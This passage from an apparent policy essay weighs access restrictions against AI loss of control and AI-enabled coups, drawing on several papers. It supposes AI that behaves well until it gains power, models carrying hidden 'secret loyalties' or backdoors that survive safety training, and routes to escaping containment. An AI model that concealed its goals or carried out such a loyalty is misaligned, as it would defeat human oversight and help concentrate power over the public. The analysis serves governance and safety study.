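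*Superintelligence Strategy* describes several ways in which people could lose control of AI. Someone might deliberately release a capable agent without safeguards. Companies and armies might hand so many decisions to AI that they could no longer manage without it. Automated AI research might outpace the measures meant to control it. A ban could prevent a deliberate release if it kept that person away from the model. It would do little about the other two, because the users are honest businesses or the developer's own staff.

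In those cases it makes more sense to limit the AI's own access than to restrict who can use it. A developer can disconnect a research system from the internet, give an agent only the permissions its task requires, and have a person approve important actions. Limiting the number of users may still help a little, since fewer deployments give the system fewer opportunities to go wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary business caution to provide much of the protection. If a robot sent to buy paperclips tried to steal them, its owner would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. This argument is persuasive for clumsy systems but less so for one that behaves well until it has power. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI's goals diverge disastrously from people's, the most speculative of the risks they discuss, and think research might show that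 the risk is zero. *Superintelligence Strategy* considers loss of control highly likely if people automate AI research at full speed with today's safeguards. Cases of AI-enabled crime can't settle this dispute, because they involve people who used AI for their own ends.

If people lost control of an AI system, closing user accounts would not contain it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) considers restricting critical infrastructure, or even shutting it down in an emergency, to contain an AI. These measures could do serious harm, so the paper recommends preparing society to cope with them, which it considers far more achievable than slowing AI development or guaranteeing that AI systems share human aims. Preparation would also help in an ordinary blackout or cyberattack. The public doesn't know whether existing plans would work if a whole country lost its critical infrastructure.

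Toh and Jain propose levels of access that narrow as systems become more capable. They also want an upper limit on capability, above which nobody should build or deploy a system, however carefully they choose the users. This limit would protect against a dangerous system in a way that no access rule can, but developers and governments would have to agree on it and detect anyone who exceeds it.

### Developers, insiders and governments

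Whoever controls access to a system can normally exempt themselves from a ban. Today this gives them limited power, because rivals have similar models and the models can't run a country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines what could happen with much stronger systems. People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and enough refusals could stop them. AI that can do the same work would remove this obstacle.

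Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. A head of government could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to one person. A developer or an insider could give a model a secret loyalty, which might stay hidden while the army and other institutions came to depend on the model. Or a small group could have exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

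A very strict access ban produces exclusive access. If one company or ministry kept the only superintelligence to itself, a group like Aum Shinrikyo couldn't use it, but nobody else would have a comparable system to help them resist the people in charge. A provider could also check every user's passport and still miss a secret loyalty, because the fault is in the model. The backdoor experiment suggests that ordinary safety training might not remove it either.

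Barnett and colleagues recognise part of this danger. They count extreme concentration of power among the risks of advanced AI, and acknowledge that their measures would significantly expand governments' authority over its development. They argue that regulating dangerous AI after its release would require much more invasive measures and might not work. That is a good reason to act early, but it leaves open who would restrain a government that used its authority to keep the strongest system for itself. The order of June 2026 has already shown how quickly a government can decide who may use a model.

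Davidson and his co-authors recommend rules that forbid AI systems from helping with a coup, even when the head of the company or the government asks. They also call for audits that look for secret loyalties, and for several independent institutions to share access to the strongest capabilities. For example, a legislature and a court could use the same system as the executive to examine the executive's actions, while the public still had no access to it.

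Sharing access adds some risk of theft. If each institution had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the model in a given year, five institutions would raise the annual risk from 0.1 percent to about 0.5 percent. The added risk may be worth accepting if sharing access gives four of the institutions a real chance of stopping the fifth from seizing power. Giving millions of people the same access would be much harder to justify, since some of them would probably belong to Bostrom's apocalyptic residual.
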